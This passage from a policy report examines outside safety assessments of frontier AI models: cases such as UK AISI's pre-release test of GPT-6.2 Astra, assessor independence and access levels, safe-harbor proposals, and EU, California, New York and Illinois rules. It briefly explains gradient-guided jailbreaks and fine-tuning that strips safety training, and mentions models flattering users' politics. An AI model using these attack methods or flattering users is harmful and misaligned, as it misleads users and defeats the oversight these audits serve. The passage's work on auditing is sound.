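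When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating. Under the 2025 version of its risk framework, a model could reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. UK AISI concluded that its results support the rating for both models. The rating concerns what a model can do rather than what its users are allowed to do with it, so the missing safeguards don't weaken that support. The missing defenders and the setup error weaken it somewhat. Still, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, so its results are outside evidence, gathered before release, on a specific judgment by the developer, which none of the other three cases quite provides.

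### The four cases under the index's rules

The verdicts in the table were made for this report by applying the index's rules, and only GPT-4's pass under the three-part rule matches an official score. The 2024 tests probably also pass that rule, because the institutes published most of their results and both developers referred to the tests, though not to the findings.

The two 2026 cases are harder to judge because METR's review was published after the risk report it concerns, and the Zero Energy results after the model launch. Whether they count toward the indicator depends on whether the developers have since referred to them. Anthropic's release of METR's 2025 review is a precedent, but it doesn't show whether the 2026 review counts.

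Under the 2025 indicators, Anthropic gets no credit for METR's disclosure of Anthropic's veto unless Anthropic also discloses the terms. Whether the 2024 tests count as external depends on scorers being as lenient about what counts as a contract as they were with OpenAI's o3.

| Assessment | Kind and timing | Three-part rule | External risk evaluation, 2025 | Pre-deployment risk evaluation, 2025 |
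|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center on GPT-4 | Model test, before release | Pass | Probable pass | Probable fail: OpenAI named the center but not the full terms |
| US and UK institutes on upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model test, before release | Probable pass | Pass if scored as leniently as o3 | Probable fail: Anthropic named the institutes but not the full terms |
| US and UK institutes on o1 | Model test, before release | Probable pass | Pass if scored as leniently as o3 | Probable fail: OpenAI named the institutes but not the full terms |
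| METR on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Review of an argument, after Mythos 5's release | Undecided: depends on a reference by Anthropic | Undecided: depends on Anthropic's disclosure of its evaluators | Fail: not an evaluation before release |
| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Model test, before release; results published after it | Undecided: depends on a reference by OpenAI | Undecided: depends on OpenAI's disclosure of its evaluators | Undecided: OpenAI would have to disclose the terms |

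## Whether assessors are independent and have enough access

All four assessments depended on a developer's consent. The index's definition of a third party does not specify how much control a developer can keep before an assessment stops being independent.

Much of the public evidence on these arrangements comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a questionnaire. Five of the eight companies in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) answered it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta answered and xAI did not. Some companies left questions blank.

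### Who pays and who chooses

All five companies in the December 2025 index said they had commissioned independent organizations to test their flagship models before release. The question defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. But Google DeepMind said it pays its testers for their time, so it must have interpreted this definition loosely. It says the payments don't depend on what the testers conclude.

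OpenAI's 2026 answers are more specific. The company gives its outside assessors free use of its models for the work and offers to pay all of them, though some decline. It says CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. For Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), it says only that they have no governance ties to it.

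A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to embarrass its client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

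The choice of assessor may matter more than the fee, because a developer can choose an unpaid tester that it expects to be gentle, or one that specializes in a risk the model handles well. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's access programs. The impression comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, a sample they call imperfect, so it's weak evidence about how OpenAI chooses participants.

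Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. Standard terms would stop a developer from bargaining for an easier audit, though the developer could still choose the auditor. Good assessors are also in limited supply. OpenAI says METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because METR lacked the capacity.

### Who sets the method and who controls publication

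Google DeepMind's external testers chose their own methods for assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then gave their analyses and raw data to the company, whose own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Choosing the methods gives testers much less independence when the company being assessed interprets the results.

A developer that stores the testers' prompts can learn what the test contains and train its next model to pass. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said in 2025 that they did not store these prompts. OpenAI said it would delete them on request when technically feasible.

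The companies' answers differed most on publication. The table shows their 2025 answers, along with the deepest access they reported giving any tester.

| Company and model | Deepest access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No answer | By testers after company review and possible redaction; the company also wrote a summary |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with safety filters off | Company's own summary only |
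| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Model without safety training or filters | Company approval needed for findings from before release, but not for separate tests of the released model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Model without safety training or filters | By testers after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Model without safety training or filters | By testers after release, without company approval |

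The questionnaire also offered a stronger option: committing in advance to reprint an outside report in the model card without redactions. No company chose it in either year.

Z.ai had the most liberal terms, but the tester, an academy under China's industry ministry, was independent only of the company and not of the state. Z.ai reported no outside testing before the release of GLM-5, its next flagship model in the index.

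A developer can review an assessor's report without censoring it. METR published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But published reports are a biased sample, because they leave out any that a developer blocked or a tester decided not to write, and readers can't tell how many there were.

### Are contracted testers compromised?

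A tester that is supposed to be a check on a developer may depend on that developer to select it, pay it, give it data and let it publish. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December index concluded that companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. The index recommended that Google DeepMind not selectively choose and pay its evaluators.

This evidence shows that paid testers have a motive and an opportunity to soften their findings, but it doesn't include a case of one doing so. METR and UK AISI have written blunt reports, but OpenAI lists both among the assessors with no financial ties to it, so their frankness is a poor guide to how paid firms behave.

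These arrangements do let invited testers see things that outsiders can't. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A researcher with an ordinary account would have had to guess at most of this. OpenAI says the access made weaknesses easier to find.

Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors would still need such access if companies published more, since companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and only experts can interpret them. Several of these writers work for organizations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more auditing. Their argument is still a good reason to invite testers and keep some details secret. But it doesn't justify giving the developer the final say over the testers' conclusions,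 because an assessor could leave out confidential details and still publish its own judgment.

### Do government institutes avoid the conflict?

Government institutes avoid part of this problem. OpenAI reports no financial ties to CAISI or UK AISI, and neither institute risks losing a paying client. But developers can refuse them access, as Anthropic reportedly refused UK AISI before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1. An institute that will need to ask for access again has some reason to be tactful, although UK AISI's report on the Mythos 5 incident suggests that this hasn't stopped it from speaking openly.

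Ministers and officials influence which risks a government institute looks at, as when the UK dropped bias from its institute's work. CAISI's remit includes assessing foreign AI systems, and the US government has an interest in how these compare with American ones. Governments are also potential customers of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped earlier bans on military uses and now seek defense partnerships. None of this shows that a government has altered a test result, but Brundage and colleagues are right to ask for auditors free of political as well as commercial influence.

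OpenAI says some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and gives some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI as examples. Withholding findings may be sensible when the tests concern biological weapons, but it limits how far others can check the work.

### What deeper access makes possible

Even a completely independent assessor can miss a danger if it has too little access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what assessors can do with different kinds of access.

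| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, handwritten jailbreaks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Attacks calculated from gradients, study of the model's internal workings, fine-tuning |
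| De facto white-box | The ability to run white-box methods on the developer's servers | All of these methods, without copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Tracing flaws to their causes, checking the developer's response, choosing better tests |

A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect the output. With gradients, a program can adjust a prompt step by step toward a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to guess and check. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Researchers have developed some of these attacks on open models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2, so outsiders can get some of the benefit of white-box access without having it.

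Safety training can hide a harmful ability without removing it, and researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can look for harmful abilities that someone who stole it, or a customer with fine-tuning access, might bring out.

Casper and colleagues use political flattery to show how internal access can help. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. The assessor can find examples by comparing outputs, but can't rule out flattery in untested conversations. An assessor with internal access can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to detect whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This isn't proof, because a better classifier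 might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because this one addresses the minimum access for an audit while the other addresses what rigorous scrutiny requires.

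How much access an assessor needs depends on what the test finds. UK AISI watched GPT-6.2 Astra break into Zero Energy, which was enough to show that it could, and looking at the weights would have added little. Deeper access matters most when a test finds nothing, because the assessor then has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

The Future of Life Institute asked about two kinds of access deeper than those in the earlier table: fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to weights or internal activity. No company reported giving either in 2025 or 2026. A model without safety training is a partial substitute for fine-tuning, since it refuses fewer requests. But most of what testers reported receiving would count as black-box access under Casper and colleagues' scheme, plus some written reasoning and internal documents.

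### Secrets, security and release dates

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A competitor could use leaked weights or training methods, and a criminal could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Technical: assessors run their tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could first develop the tests on a mock version of the model.
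- Physical: assessors work at the developer's site in a secure room. Nuclear inspectors already visit facilities in this way.
- Legal: contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

None of these removes the risk entirely. With enough of the right internal data, an assessor might be able to reconstruct a model's weights, so the authors suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more know-how to competitors than an auditor would. This is a fair reply to the trade-secret objection but a weaker one to the worry about theft of the weights, because every extra person with access adds some risk.

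Release schedules are harder to accommodate. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind gave more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with interim findings before launch and further testing afterwards. In the 2026 index, OpenAI also said that outside tests ended after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so even a test before public release can come too late for risks inside the company.

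Brundage and colleagues propose separating some audit work from the release schedule. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or incident. OpenAI and METR have begun a pilot along these lines, with regular assessments of risks from automated AI research and loss of control. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit relied on the company's word. They think the best current audits reach only the lowest level. The highest level, which they say is not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

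### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can avoid many of these conflicts by testing a released model without asking the developer. But Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies' policies in 2024 and found that the terms of popular AI services prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaking. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

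The proposed safe harbor has two parts. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who test its model in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical part, the company promises not to penalize these testers' accounts. Universities or other trusted organizations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

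Criminals might claim to be researchers. The proposal addresses this by making protection depend on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a company that sees someone extracting weapons instructions has to decide right away whether to block them. Approval in advance would help, but it would bring back some gatekeeping. A safe harbor also wouldn't protect researchers against criminal charges or give them deeper access. Still, the request is modest, and OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

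*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Shared infrastructure matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a report to a single developer can leave the rest exposed.

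Existing reward programs meet only part of this need. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer five biology questions, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000 in a private program. Both require confidentiality agreements, so the companies may fix the flaws testers find without the public learning about them.

### Assessment or disclosure: what the rules require

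The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires an outside assessment, while California's SB 53 requires only disclosure about one. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. They must also give evaluators adequate time, information and access. The examples of access include gradients and internal activity, which go beyond anything the surveyed companies reported giving.

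A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a great deal while assessors are scarce.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined. The 2026 index, which uses evidence up to June 3, found no public mention of outside testing before release for Mistral's Large 3, and none specified in the system card for xAI's Grok 4.1. An exemption may apply or the testing may be private, so this doesn't prove a breach. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI, the European Commission was not due to gain its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026.

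California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer could presumably comply by reporting that none were. An earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

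New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement during negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Illinois kept the requirement in its own law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

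| Rule | Does it require an outside assessment? | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exemptions | Systemic risks of the model | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Law; audits begin in 2028 |

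Illinois also has the most detailed rules on independence. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms tied to the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. However, the developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor measures its conduct against a framework the developer wrote, so vague commitments will be easier to keep.
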